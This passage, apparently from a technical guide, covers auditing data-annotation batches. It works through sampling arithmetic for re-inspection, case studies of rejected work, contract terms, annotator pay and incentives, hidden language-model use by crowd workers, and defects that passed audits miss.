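The 1989 military standard defines average outgoing quality on the assumption that failed batches are "effectively 100 percent inspected" and that good items replace all the defective ones. People who correct annotations miss some defects. If they remove only a share g, the failed batches keep the rest:

average outgoing quality = P × p × (N − n)/N + (1 − P) × (1 − g) × p

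For the plan that checks 175 of 1,000 comments, a g of 60% changes the result as follows:

| Error rate on arrival | Perfect correction | 60% of defects removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 3% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| 5% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| 8% | under 0.1% | 3.2% |
| 12% | practically zero | 4.8% |
| 20% | practically zero | 8.0% |

The second curve has no peak because batches that arrive with more errors also end up with more, so the plan no longer guarantees an upper limit on the error rate. Correctors can also introduce errors. If they wrongly change 1% of the good items in a failed batch, its error rate rises by nearly one percentage point.

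A failed batch needs a second audit after correction. A batch that arrives with 8% errors and returns with 3.2% has roughly a two-in-three chance of passing the same sampling plan. The Department of Defense's 1963 standard allows a failed batch to return only after the supplier has re-examined every unit and removed or corrected all the defective ones. The buyer's side then decides whether the second inspection is normal or tightened, and whether it covers all defect types or only those that caused the failure. Covering all types is safer for annotation, because an annotator who fixes a box's boundary may accidentally change its class.

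### Cracks in the Foundation

*Cracks in the Foundation* (Farronato, Avogaro and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually full figures on rejected work. Its dataset contains 12,896 photographs of bridges and other European structures, collected over five years. An annotation company outlined 103,827 patches of damage, about eight per image, in six classes that include cracks, rust and algae. Some cracks are only a few pixels wide.

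Majority voting had failed early in the project. When several non-experts labelled the same images, they scored only 25% on a measure of whether they had marked the same damage, though their outlines matched fairly well (68%) where they had. They mainly disagreed about whether there was any damage, and a vote among people without engineering knowledge can't settle that.

The team relied on review instead, in this order:

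1. Researchers and civil engineers wrote guidelines with examples of each class and of things easily mistaken for it. There were separate versions for drones, phones and other cameras, and for different types of structure.
2. For each new combination of camera and structure, the company first delivered a pilot of 10 to 50 images. The researchers reviewed all of it and repeated the process until the quality was acceptable.
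3. The company then annotated a full batch of about 500 to 1,000 images and did its own internal review.
4. The researchers, trained by engineers, reviewed the first five batches completely, partly to check that a 10% sample would give a fair picture of a batch.
5. From then on, they reviewed 10% of the images in each batch. If more than 10% of the marks were false, or more than 10% of the damage was missed, the whole batch went back. Otherwise they repaired the errors they had found and accepted it.

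Eight of the 15 batches failed their first review. The worst rates were 49% false marks and 42% missed damage. The company had already checked this work, and the annotators had passed a pilot. A pilot can expose gaps in the guidelines, but 50 images are too few to show how a team will perform over 1,000. People may also take more care with work they know someone will check in full.

Failed batches were re-annotated or corrected in full, then reviewed again. Across the project, this led to 47,795 corrections in 2,922 images (23% of the dataset). That is about 16 corrections per image, twice the average number of marks per image in the finished data, so the corrections were concentrated in crowded images or in images corrected more than once. Eight failed batches of at least 500 images each would contain at least 4,000 images, so many of those images must have stayed unchanged, unless the count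 leaves out some of the annotation company's own corrections.

The outlines needed much less correction than the decisions about what to mark. Farronato and colleagues compared the old and new outlines within three pixels of the edge. The overlap was at least 97% for cracks, spalling (flaking concrete) and rust, 91% for algae, and 79% for networks of cracks, whose edges are vague. Reviewers rarely changed the class assigned to an annotation.

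### What remained in the accepted batches

Accepted batches had average final error rates of about 3% for false marks and 4% for missed damage. Clean batches had rates below 1%, but in the hardest cases up to 10% of the rust or algae was still unmarked. These figures are projections from the last sample before acceptance. The researchers corrected only the errors in that sample, so any errors in the other 90% of the images remained.

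The published totals allow a rough estimate of how many errors that is:

- The unreviewed 90% has about 93,400 marks. If 3% are false, that makes 2,800 false marks.
- The other 90,600 marks show real damage. If they are 96% of the damage present, another 3,800 patches have no mark.

Together, that is about 6,600 errors in 11,600 images. If the errors were scattered at random, 43% of the images would have at least one. Errors cluster in practice, so the share is probably lower, but it is still likely to be far above the 3% and 4% for single marks. The total number of errors would be about a third lower if the five fully reviewed batches are among the 15 and contain no remaining errors.

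The review loop removed most of the high first-round error, at least where the first rates were near 50%. Farronato and colleagues write that none of it "is present in the released data", which is too strong given their own projection. That projection may also be slightly low, because the final sample is always one that passed, and a batch near the 10% limit is more likely to pass when its sample happens to look better than the rest. Moreover, the rates measure disagreement with the reviewers, who also had to judge whether dark lines were cracks or shadows.

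### Inspecting until the batch passes

A passing final sample is weaker evidence when several samples failed before it. *CDCONV* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) is a collection of short Chinese conversations in which annotators marked whether a chatbot contradicted itself. The researchers checked 100 random conversations from each batch, gave feedback, and told the annotators to amend their work. They then drew another sample and repeated the process until 95% of a sample passed.

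The project's annotators improved. It had five batches of increasing size, 17,000 conversations in all, and only the first two failed their first check. Both were actually revised before being checked again. Everyone had practised on 50 conversations before starting. Two people labelled each conversation independently, and a third joined them to settle disagreements.

The same rule is dangerous when the revision is superficial. Suppose 8% of a large batch is wrong and the annotators change nothing. A sample of 100 passes if it contains at most five errors, which happens 18% of the time by the binomial formula used for control items. If P is the chance of passing one check, the chance of passing at least one of k independent checks is

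1 − (1 − P)ᵏ

With three samples, this is 1 − 0.82³ = 45%. The chance grows with every further round:

| True error rate, unchanged | Passes the first check | Passes within three checks | Passes within ten checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 8% | 18% | 45% | 86% |
| 10% | 6% | 16% | 45% |

With no limit on the number of inspection rounds, every batch in the table eventually passes. Repairing the defects found in each round hardly changes this, because in a batch of 2,000 with 160 errors, the repairs after each failed sample would remove only eight or nine.

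Drug manufacturers have met the same problem. According to BioPharm International, a trade publication, some companies retested a lot until one sample fell within the permitted range, and then accepted the lot on that result. The industry calls this "testing into compliance". An annotation buyer may do it without meaning to cheat, because the deadline is close and another 100 checks cost less than another week of re-work.

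### Making the second inspection count

If nobody has changed the batch, a new sample only adds information about the same work, so the buyer should pool the results. Three samples of 100 become one sample of 300 with a limit of 15 errors. A batch with an 8% error rate passes that test 2.9% of the time, compared with 45% if passing any one of the three samples is enough.

After real re-work, the old results no longer describe the batch, so the second inspection can disregard them. It should be stricter than the first, because the batch has already failed once. For example, the buyer could check 200 conversations and accept at most eight errors. A batch that still had 8% errors after re-work would pass this second check only 1.8% of the time. Its overall chance of acceptance would be 18% + 82% × 1.8% = 19.5%, barely more than the 18% with a single check. A batch that the annotators had brought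 down to 2% errors would pass the second check 98% of the time.

The number of rounds also needs a limit. If the buyer wants an unimproved bad batch to have at most a 20% chance of passing in three attempts, each attempt can have at most a 1 − 0.8^(1/3) = 7.2% chance. For a bad batch with an 8% error rate and samples of 100, the buyer then has to accept at most three errors per sample instead of five. This stricter threshold also fails more good batches, and one with 2% errors would pass each attempt only 86% of the time. Allowing two attempts, with a larger sample for the second, is usually better. After a second failure, carelessness alone is unlikely to be the cause, and the buyer should change the annotators or the guidelines, or have someone check every item.

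To tell whether a batch was properly re-worked, the buyer needs to check items outside the original audit sample. Annotators who receive a list of 32 defective images may fix only those 32 and return the batch. Software can compare the old and new versions to show which images changed. If the audit suggested that the batch had 160 defective images and only the 32 on the list have changed, the buyer can send it back without another inspection. Even if many images have changed, the changes may not be improvements, so the buyer should draw a new random sample from the whole batch. It should include enough previously uninspected images to judge them separately.

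Sun, wangdexian and colleagues (2026), in *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*, separated these two kinds of check. Their annotators corrected machine transcriptions of 570 difficult business documents, such as very wide charts and tables that continue over several pages. A second person tagged errors, returned the document for correction, and then rechecked the tagged places. This recheck confirms the repairs but can miss a new error elsewhere on the page, so senior staff also audited a sample of about 10%, drawn from each type of document. If accuracy in the sample was below 98%, the whole batch went back for a full review.

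### The price of repeated rounds

Of those 570 documents, 188 passed without a correction, 376 needed one or two rounds of correction, and six needed more. A schedule that allowed for only one review would have been too short for two-thirds of them.

Repeated rounds of correction add the most work when each item takes hours. *FINCH (2025)* tests AI agents on 172 finance and accounting jobs, such as updating a valuation across several linked spreadsheets. One expert prepared each job, and usually two others reviewed it. About 40% of the jobs needed at least one revision, and more than 20 went through three or more rounds of quality control. The work took over 700 expert hours in total, or about four per job.

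The hours cover preparation as well as review, so they don't show how long a round takes. But the counts give a minimum number of rounds. If 103 jobs took one round, 49 took two and 20 took three, the total is 261, about 50% more than the 172 needed for a single pass. A buyer who budgets for one review of difficult material should expect to run out of money or accept work that still needs revision.

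Repeated rounds can still be worthwhile when the task itself is difficult. The *FINCH* team held regular discussions to settle hard cases and align standards, and what the experts learn from one job can prevent errors in the next. The *CDCONV* project followed this pattern, with failures only in the first two batches. If the fifth batch needs as many rounds as the first, the feedback isn't reaching the annotators or they can't act on it, and the buyer is paying inspectors to do the annotators' work.

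### When new guidelines reopen old batches

Re-work often leads to a better rule, which can turn labels that were already accepted into defects. Farronato and colleagues kept their guidelines as a "living document" for five years. When annotators found an ambiguous case, the engineers resolved it and added it as an example. Later batches benefit from this, but early batches were labeled with fewer examples and miss the benefit unless someone goes back to them. The dataset also assigns whole batches to training or testing, so the training and test data could end up labeled under different rules.

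Some changes to the labelling instructions don't require people to re-annotate anything. If an instruction is reworded for clarity and no labelling decision changes, the old labels remain valid. If the buyer merges two classes, such as "van" and "truck", software can rename the labels. If the buyer splits a class or adds one, someone has to look at the images again.

For other changes, the buyer can measure how much of the old work is now wrong. Suppose the carmaker decides after eight batches that riders on scooters count as pedestrians. An inspector draws 400 images at random from the 16,000 already accepted and looks only for scooter riders without a box. If 12 images contain one, about 3% of the old images are newly defective. Another 2% were already wrong, so the error rate is now about 5%, which the buyer had called unacceptable, and the old batches should be reopened. If only one of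 the 400 images has the defect, correcting future batches and recording the difference might be enough for training data. A test set should be corrected even then, because it needs stricter limits.

Reopened work can be corrected without annotating everything again. Searching all 16,000 images for scooters would take 178 hours at 40 seconds each, but if a detection model picks out 1,000 likely images, people can check those in about 11 hours. They should then inspect a random sample of the rest. If they find no unmarked riders in a sample of 300, the rule of three puts the share of the remaining images with unmarked riders below 1%, with 95% confidence.

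None of this is possible unless the buyer knows which rule each item followed, so every label needs to be stored with the version number of its guidelines. The stored answers to the control items also need to be updated when a rule changes. If they still leave out scooter riders, annotators will fail for following the new rule and pass if they never read it.

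## Terms and incentives for crowd workers and annotation companies

A buyer's options after a poor audit result depend on whether the work came from a crowd platform or an annotation company. On a crowd platform, the buyer sees each worker's submissions and can reject them one at a time. An annotation company delivers whole batches that its own reviewers have already corrected. The buyer can send a batch back, but often doesn't know who labelled which item or what the reviewers changed.

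### Rejecting a single submission

When a buyer on Mechanical Turk rejects a submission, the worker isn't paid for it and their approval rate, the share of past tasks that buyers accepted, falls. Buyers often admit only workers with a rate of at least 98%. A worker with 990 approvals in 1,000 tasks falls below that line after 11 more rejections, and then needs 39 approvals in a row to return to 98%. A buyer with one unclear rule can therefore make a good worker ineligible for other buyers' jobs.

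In *TWEET-FID*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) limited the damage from rejecting work by making rejections temporary. They paid Mechanical Turk workers $0.10 per tweet to mark signs of food poisoning. When they rejected poor work, other workers redid the tweets. Once a tweet had at least five good annotations, the team approved the rejected ones as well. This costs more because the buyer also pays for bad work. If 20% of the work is poor, each good annotation costs $0.125 instead of $0.10.

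The team also limited each worker to ten tasks per batch. In a pilot with 110 workers, two had taken more than 80 tasks each, and over half of their work was poor.

Temporary rejection was a sensible precaution because the team measured quality by how closely a worker's annotations matched those of others, so the only worker who understood a rule would have looked careless. In the pilot, dropping the annotations that matched least raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.61, where 1 is perfect, but agreement would have risen even if some of the dropped annotations had been right.

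### Four companies and a crowd platform

*Quality Assured* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) compared four annotation companies with Mechanical Turk on outlining surgical instruments in video frames from keyhole operations. The study covers 57,648 masks, 924 annotators (708 of them crowd workers) and 34 reviewers at the companies.

Every provider labelled the same 234 frames four times with each of three sets of instructions. The shortest had 168 words, the next had 446 words with more examples and exceptions, and the longest had 961 words plus pictures. Each annotator saw only one version. A software company ran the work as an ordinary project, so the annotation companies had no reason to make a special effort.

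About 20% of the images from Mechanical Turk were spam, meaning deliberately poor work submitted to collect the payment, while the companies delivered no spam. An engineer checked every image for spam, using the time taken as a further clue. The spam occurred even though all the crowd workers had an approval rate of at least 98% and more than 5,000 completed tasks.

The companies also delivered more than twice the proportion of images without a severe error, which Rädsch and colleagues define as a missed or falsely marked instrument. Their prices, including internal review, were between 24.5% and 81.5% of what the same work cost on Mechanical Turk.

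Part of the gap in quality may come from practice, because each company annotator labelled 72 images and each crowd worker only four. The two groups also used different software. Mechanical Turk is only one platform, and it has a worse record than some others.

### What internal review changed

At the companies, a reviewer checked every mask and edited it where necessary. Buyers normally receive only the edited version, but the software company's system saved both versions, so Rädsch and colleagues could compare how much each overlapped with the reference. With either of the two longer sets of instructions, review left the median overlap unchanged at two companies and raised it by less than 2% at the other two.

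The supplement also gives the share of images with a severe error before and after review:

| Instructions | Company 1 | Company 2 | Company 3 | Company 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 168 words | 18% → 17% | 22% → 28% | 21% → 19% | 18% → 17% |
| 446 words | 20% → 20% | 19% → 13% | 25% → 17% | 12% → 12% |
| 961 words and pictures | 10% → 10% | 14% → 11% | 16% → 12% | 9% → 9% |

With the shortest instructions, review made no difference on average (19.8% before and 20.3% after), and at Company 2 it made the work worse. Reviewers who have the same short instructions as the annotators can't judge the work much better than they can. The longest instructions lowered the average to 12.3% without review, and review lowered it further to 10.5%.

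Rädsch and colleagues conclude that buyers should improve their instructions before they pay for more review, and the table supports this. They also write that internal review brings "only marginal improvements, if any", but this is too strong for Companies 2 and 3. With the 446-word instructions, review reduced the number of images with severe errors by about a third at both companies. The median doesn't show this because most masks were already nearly perfect. On a second measure, which compares the outlines, the median was at least 0.97 out of 1 in every case, but Company 2's 25th-percentile score rose from 0.66 to 0.92 with review.

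The number of edits is a poor measure of a review's value. Company 1's reviewers changed about one image in three and Company 4's one in ten, yet Company 4 delivered better masks with both longer versions. Review was more likely to help on difficult images, such as those with underexposed or overlapping instruments, so a company could concentrate its reviewers on those.

The study covers one kind of surgical image. The reviewers edited the masks themselves, so the results don't show what happens when reviewers return work with an explanation and annotators learn from it. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers refused to answer the companies' questions about the instructions, though a normal buyer would answer them. Because the shortest instructions always came first, later rounds may have benefited from what managers had learned in earlier ones.

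Later work doesn't settle whether the result holds for other material. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compares experts, students, crowd workers and a language model, but doesn't include an annotation company. *Cracks in the Foundation*, the project on damaged bridges, is more relevant because it used one. Eight of its 15 batches failed the buyer's first audit even though the company had already reviewed them. Without the unreviewed labels, nobody can tell how many errors that review removed.

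### What a contract should settle

Most quarrels over a rejected batch concern something the two sides could have agreed beforehand. For batches of 1,000 comments labelled as spam or not spam, the terms might look like this:

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Guideline version | Version 1.3 applies. A new version applies only to batches that start after it. |
| Defect | A label that contradicts the guidelines. Cases the guidelines don't settle do not count. |
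| Sample | 175 comments, drawn after delivery with a random seed that neither side controls |
| Threshold | The buyer accepts the batch with up to six defective comments. |
| Re-work | The company returns the batch within five working days. It pays if annotators broke a clear rule. The buyer pays if the rule was missing, unclear or new. |
| Disputes | The company can contest a defect within three working days. An expert whom both sides have named decides. |
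| Access to labels | The buyer receives the labels from before and after internal review, with a code for each annotator. |

*A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (Peng, Saeeda and colleagues, 2025) offers a two-part template that covers several of these terms. The first part is a "negotiation card" on which the buyer and the company record what the data is for, which situations it must cover, the privacy rules, the classes and file format, the audits, and who may change the guidelines. The second part turns these agreements into a list of individual rules, each with a trigger, an action, a reason and a test.

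Their worked example is a system that brakes automatically for people in city traffic. The company delivers 1,000 frames a week, and the buyer audits 10% of them. The annotators must find more than 99% of pedestrians and riders and tell the two apart with more than 95% precision. Every batch carries the version numbers of the card and the rules, and a major new version requires retraining all the annotators. Annotators flag ambiguous frames, which engineers from both sides discuss in a weekly call.

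Even this careful example leaves room for a dispute. The card lists missed people as "grounds for batch rejection" but doesn't specify whether one missed person is enough. If the 100 audited frames show 300 people, a batch with a single miss would be rejected under one reading, while up to two misses would be accepted under the other. Several rules have no test beyond "Verified during data review", which doesn't specify what an inspector should count. The template also has no field for who pays for re-work or how the company can appeal.

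Peng and colleagues checked the template against the 18 recurring problems from the earlier interviews on automated driving and found that it addresses at least one cause of each. They did this on paper rather than in a live project, and some of them had drawn up the list of problems.

An appeal procedure can also bias the audit in the company's favor. A company will contest defects that the inspector flagged wrongly, but it has no reason to report defects that the inspector missed. Suppose 5% of the comments in a batch are defective, and the inspector catches 80% of defects and wrongly flags 1% of good comments. The observed defect rate is about 5%, and the batch has a 20% chance of passing under the terms above. If appeals remove every wrong flag, the observed rate falls to 4% and the chance of passing rises to 43%. The expert should therefore also recheck a random selection of the comments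 the inspector passed.

A buyer with access to unreviewed labels can repeat the comparison that Rädsch and colleagues made. One way to get this access is to supply the annotation software. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta built its own tool for rating chatbot replies in 47 language varieties. The team could check for missing or inconsistent data itself, and it used the tool to screen more than 1,000 annotators before they started.

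The buyer should also receive these labels with each batch, not at the end of the contract. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Sama, a well-known annotation company, is winding down its operations. A company in liquidation can't redo a failed batch, and the buyer may struggle to recover anything the company hasn't delivered.

### Who pays for re-work: AIMS.au

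Bora, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *AIMS.AU*, give an unusually open account of hiring an annotation company. They needed annotators to read 5,670 statements in which firms operating in Australia report their actions on modern slavery, and mark the sentences containing information the law requires. They approached several companies, shortlisted two and chose one. The company had to accept clauses on subcontracting, modern slavery and diversity, and show it had a sound quality process and a good tool for PDF files.

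The researchers tested the guidelines on themselves until no general pattern of errors remained. The company then tried them on a small sample, and the researchers checked the result. The guidelines still had to change for the questions about who had approved and signed a statement and which firm was reporting, and annotators redid about 1,000 statements, or 18% of the total.

During that phase, one annotator read each statement, and the researchers inspected ten random statements a week. A sample of that size has a 60% chance of missing a misreading that affects 5% of statements. For the harder questions in the second phase, two annotators read each statement independently, and a third corrected the annotations if the two agreed too little.

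Bora and colleagues don't say who paid for the 1,000 repeats. They estimate that the company received at least $18 per hour of annotation. If each repeat took 15 minutes, the repeats would have taken 250 hours and cost at least $4,500. Since the guidelines were at fault, the buyer should pay for them. If the company has to pay, it will probably recover the money from its annotators or by spending less time on the next batch.

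The $18 is also what the company received, not what the annotators earned. Bora and colleagues believe the wages were fair after the company's costs, but this is an estimate, and they had asked the company for a better figure. A buyer who cares about wages needs a contract clause that sets a minimum and lets someone check that it is paid.

Re-work costs far more when the annotators are experts. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys. Redoing ten answers that took four hours each could then cost $16,000, while replacing 100 annotations at the rate Hu and colleagues paid costs $10. For expert work, it makes sense to agree on the first few answers before anyone writes the rest.

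### Pay per item, bonuses and fear

Pay per item rewards speed. At $0.10 an item, an annotator who takes 50 seconds per item earns $7.20 an hour, and one who takes 25 seconds earns $14.40. If 30% of the faster annotator's work is defective, and the buyer inspects a tenth of it and refuses to pay for the defects found, the annotator loses only 3% of the pay and still earns $13.97 an hour.

A buyer could raise the stakes by inspecting ten items in every 100 and paying nothing for all 100 if three or more are wrong:

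| Annotator | Time per item | Error rate | Chance of losing the pay | Average hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 seconds | 5% | 1% | $7.12 |
| Careful, but unsure of the rules | 50 seconds | 15% | 18% | $5.91 |
| Hurried | 25 seconds | 30% | 62% | $5.51 |

Annotators no longer earn more by rushing, but the second annotator, who is trying just as hard as the first, loses 83 minutes' wages in almost one batch out of five. Unpaid re-work has a similar effect. An annotator who redoes all 100 items without pay earns $3.60 an hour, even if the buyer's unclear rule caused the re-work. It is fairer to pay for the time worked, use the audit to find out who needs training, and stop giving work to people who don't improve. Ghosh and colleagues scheduled working time for corrections and trained annotators to find their own mistakes, for example by searching for keywords.

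When audit samples are small, bonuses for good scores depend partly on luck. If a bonus requires ten correct items out of ten, an annotator with a 5% error rate gets it 60% of the time and one with a 10% error rate gets it 35% of the time. Scores from several hundred items would be a better basis, but the bonus may still have little effect. In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, people checked figures extracted by AI, and a bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference.

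Annotators who are paid by their scores will also fit their work to the checklist. The scoring of the basil summary deducted five points for an unsupported claim and one for an omission. An annotator who thinks a fact has more than a 20% chance of being unsupported will score better by leaving it out, because the expected deduction for including it is more than one point. The summaries would then score well but contain less information. A buyer can check for this by tracking the amount of information in the summaries as well as the number of defects.

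Annotators who expect a rejection for every mistake have reason to guess at ambiguous cases and hope that the inspector agrees, instead of flagging them. The flags in the DARS example only work if annotators are paid for flagged items and the audit doesn't count those items as defects. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* quotes one contractor, who rated answers from Google's chatbot in 2023, as saying that a "culture of fear is not conducive to getting the quality" the company wanted.

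*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists similar complaints from data workers in the United States, including unpaid training, time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and loss of access to work. A worker called Katya in 凤凰网's account of Mercor liked her first project and found the pay good, but nobody told her who the client was or what the data was for. The project was paused after two days and then cancelled. When the next offer came, she had 45 minutes to join the introductory call on a Sunday evening, and she worked until she had to sleep. These are poor conditions for careful work, and annotators who don't know what a label is for can't notice when a rule defeats its purpose.

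Suppliers also keep ratings of workers that the workers may never see. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes spreadsheets that Scale AI, one of the largest suppliers, had left open to the public. They listed contractors' private email addresses beside labels such as "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating". A supplier needs such records to manage thousands of people, but a contractor labelled "cheating" should be able to find out and respond.

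### Annotators who use language models without saying so

An annotator paid per text can have a chatbot write it. The buyer then pays for human work and receives a model's output, which may pass every item on the checklist.

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) measured how often survey participants appeared to use language models. In July and August 2025, they ran a five-minute survey about drones on two platforms and recorded what participants typed, copied and pasted. They suspected participants of using a language model if they copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or admitted to using one. They flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. All participants had approval rates above 98%.

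The groups were small, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. However, these people were giving opinions rather than annotating, and nobody knows for certain which answers came from a model. Xu and Malkin cite an earlier study in which Mechanical Turk workers summarised texts, a task closer to annotation. It estimated that 33–46% of them used a language model.

Measures to stop workers using AI had mixed results. When the survey asked people on Prolific not to use AI, Xu and Malkin flagged nobody, down from four people, but the drop could be due to chance. On Mechanical Turk, they blocked copying and pasting, but at least 27.5% of participants may still have used a model, and 29.4% gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions. The block may have led some people to write careless answers instead of pasting fluent ones from a model.

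Researchers who collect written answers know the problem well. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 of them between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 had noticed answers from language models. That figure counts researchers and not texts, and it leaves out those who failed to notice. The 44 responded in different ways, and could name several:

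| Response | Share of the 44 |
|---|---|
| Excluded the answers | 57% |
| Rejected the submissions | 39% |
| Blocked the workers | 39% |
| Took no action against the workers | 30% |
| Withheld payment | 16% |
| Kept the answers without marking them | 14% |

The grounds for these penalties were often weak. The two most common signs, each named by 28 of the 44, were a style that sounds like AI and unusually fast work. But the people Xu and Malkin suspected took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the rest, although that difference could be chance. Style was also only a rough guide. When two researchers read the answers and judged which ones came from a model, the copying records and admissions did not support 20% of their suspicions.

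Annotation companies face the same problem. The news site Futurism summarises internal documents, obtained by the magazine *Inc.*, about a Scale AI project to train Google's models in 2023 and 2024. According to the documents, contractors submitted large amounts of gibberish, false information and text from ChatGPT, and often still got paid. Scale AI disputes the story. A spokesperson quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) said the company screened out spam before delivering any data.

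Both accounts could be partly true, since the documents concern what contractors submitted and the reply concerns what Google received. Resolving the question would require comparing the labels before and after internal review and auditing the delivery.

A joint audit can prevent some of these disputes. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), annotators from a supplier chose between chatbot replies and explained their choices. The buyer trained its own auditors and the supplier's managers to grade the explanations the same way. A group of annotators could start the main work only when it had passed 85% of the attention tests and at least 85% of its explanations were of medium or high quality. The project later removed more than 350 annotators who had failed several checks. It also removed people for copying and pasting their explanations, or on suspicion of using AI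 to write them. Suspicion is weak grounds for ending someone's work, so annotators need a chance to respond.

Better evidence requires closer monitoring. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, and they told participants about it in the consent form. Keystroke recording is now part of a legal dispute over Outlier, Scale AI's platform for freelancers who train AI. *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (Euronews, 2026) reports accusations that Scale AI spies on these workers. The privacy group noyb alleges that up to 19 trackers follow them and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, according to *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a Reuters report. Scale AI rejects the claims, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them (Popular AI, *The people training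 AI say they're being surveilled*, 2026). As of early November 2026, no regulator had found wrongdoing.

A contract should therefore specify which uses of a language model are allowed, such as correcting spelling, and what the annotation tool records. It can also protect the pay of workers who admit to using a model. Xu and Malkin asked participants whether they had used AI and promised that the answer would not affect their pay. On Mechanical Turk, 38.8% said yes, but nobody on Prolific did, including the people whose copying had revealed their AI use.

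## What a passed audit does and does not show

Suppose an inspector checks 175 of 1,000 comments, finds six wrong labels, and the batch passes. By the exact method, at most 63 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, with 95% confidence. If the inspector is known to catch 80% of wrong labels and never flags a right one, the limit rises to 63/0.8, or about 79. The buyer can then state, with 95% confidence, that no more than 7.9% of the labels in this batch violated version 1.3 of the guidelines on the day of the audit.

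That limit holds only if the buyer drew the 175 comments at random. It covers only the defects on the checklist, so a batch full of duplicate comments can pass if nobody asked the inspector to look for duplicates. It is an average for the whole batch, and it doesn't apply to the next batch or to labels changed after the audit.

### Groups hidden by the average

Suppose 3% of 10,000 street images are defective, but the rate is 30% among the 5% of images that show roadworks. The roadworks images then contribute 0.05 × 30% = 1.5 percentage points, which is half of the defects. The defect rate among the other images is 1.5% / 0.95 ≈ 1.6%.

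A random sample of 100 contains five roadworks images on average, with one or two of them defective. There is a 22% chance that it contains no defective roadworks images. If the inspector finds one defective image among five roadworks images, the exact 95% interval for the group's defect rate runs from 0.5% to 72%. Estimating a rate of 30% to within 10 percentage points takes about 81 roadworks images, and a simple random sample would need about 1,600 images to include that many. Sampling the group separately takes far fewer images, but the buyer has to suspect beforehand that roadworks cause trouble.

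Label errors can be concentrated in groups of items that are hard to foresee. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) studied ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes long used to compare vision models. A recent relabelling by hand found that 11.1% of the labels on its 50,000 validation images were wrong. Guo ran 66 classifiers on these images, and there were 1,892 that every classifier got wrong. Among those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label. A random sample of 100 validation images would include only about four of the 1,892.

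The group of items audited matters because benchmark makers often keep only the items that current models fail. ImageNet-Hard was built this way, and 32% of the images it took from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. Careful selection by people can prevent this. ImageNet-A also started from images that a model misclassified, but annotators then picked clear pictures of single objects. A blind check by one annotator found that about 10% of its labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. A buyer who filters a batch after it has passed therefore needs to audit what remains.

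### Rare but serious defects

Suppose 10 of 10,000 medical notes still contain a patient's real name. The probability that a sample of n notes misses all ten is C(9,990, n)/C(10,000, n), which is 90% for a sample of 100 and 74% for a sample of 300. The buyer would have to inspect about 2,600 notes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The same arithmetic applies to harmful items planted on purpose.

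A larger sample is therefore a poor defence against defects this rare. If a single real name is unacceptable, software has to search every note for names, and people have to check what it finds.

### Mistakes that everyone shares

If the guidelines contain a mistake and both annotators and inspectors follow them, the inspectors count no defects. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) gives an example from BIRD, a test in which AI systems turn questions into database queries. One question asks which special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 to 12. The note supplied with it equates those grades with "K-12", which includes kindergarten. The stored query also counts kindergarten pupils, so an inspector who compares it with the note will find nothing wrong.

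The BIRD test used double-blind annotation followed by expert review, but Jin and Zhu still found errors in 52.8% of 498 examples. Spider 2.0-Snow, a newer test, had 45% of its examples corrected in a first round of validation and 5% in a second. Of the 121 examples with public answers, 62.8% were still faulty, even though such a drop in corrections usually suggests that few errors are left. Both error rates include ambiguous questions. An earlier team reported a rate of 32.3% for BIRD, and part of the gap between that and 52.8% may come from a stricter standard.

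Sharing definitions makes labels more consistent, but it also spreads mistakes. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) describe the recent relabelling of ImageNet that Guo used, in which seven trained annotators recorded the meaning of each class in a shared table. Volkov and colleagues point out that one wrong definition affects every image that contains the class. A software bug can also affect many labels at once. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of rated chatbot replies. Nobody noticed the bug until someone inspected the data by hand months after release, and correcting it changed the preferred reply in nearly half of the examples.

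An explanation supplied with the work can also lead an inspector to repeat a mistake. In *PaperAnchor* (2026), an AI writing agent added numbers to papers and recorded a recipe for calculating each one. A model that could read the recipes reported 40 errors among the numbers it audited. A blind re-audit without the recipes disagreed with 17 of these verdicts. In about ten of the 17, the first audit had followed a recipe that calculated a different quantity, for example by using the wrong baseline.

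More reviewers may not help if they all have the same information. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented 500 programming tasks as validated by people, after three engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit of 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests, for example, accept a solution only if it uses a function name that the task description never mentions.

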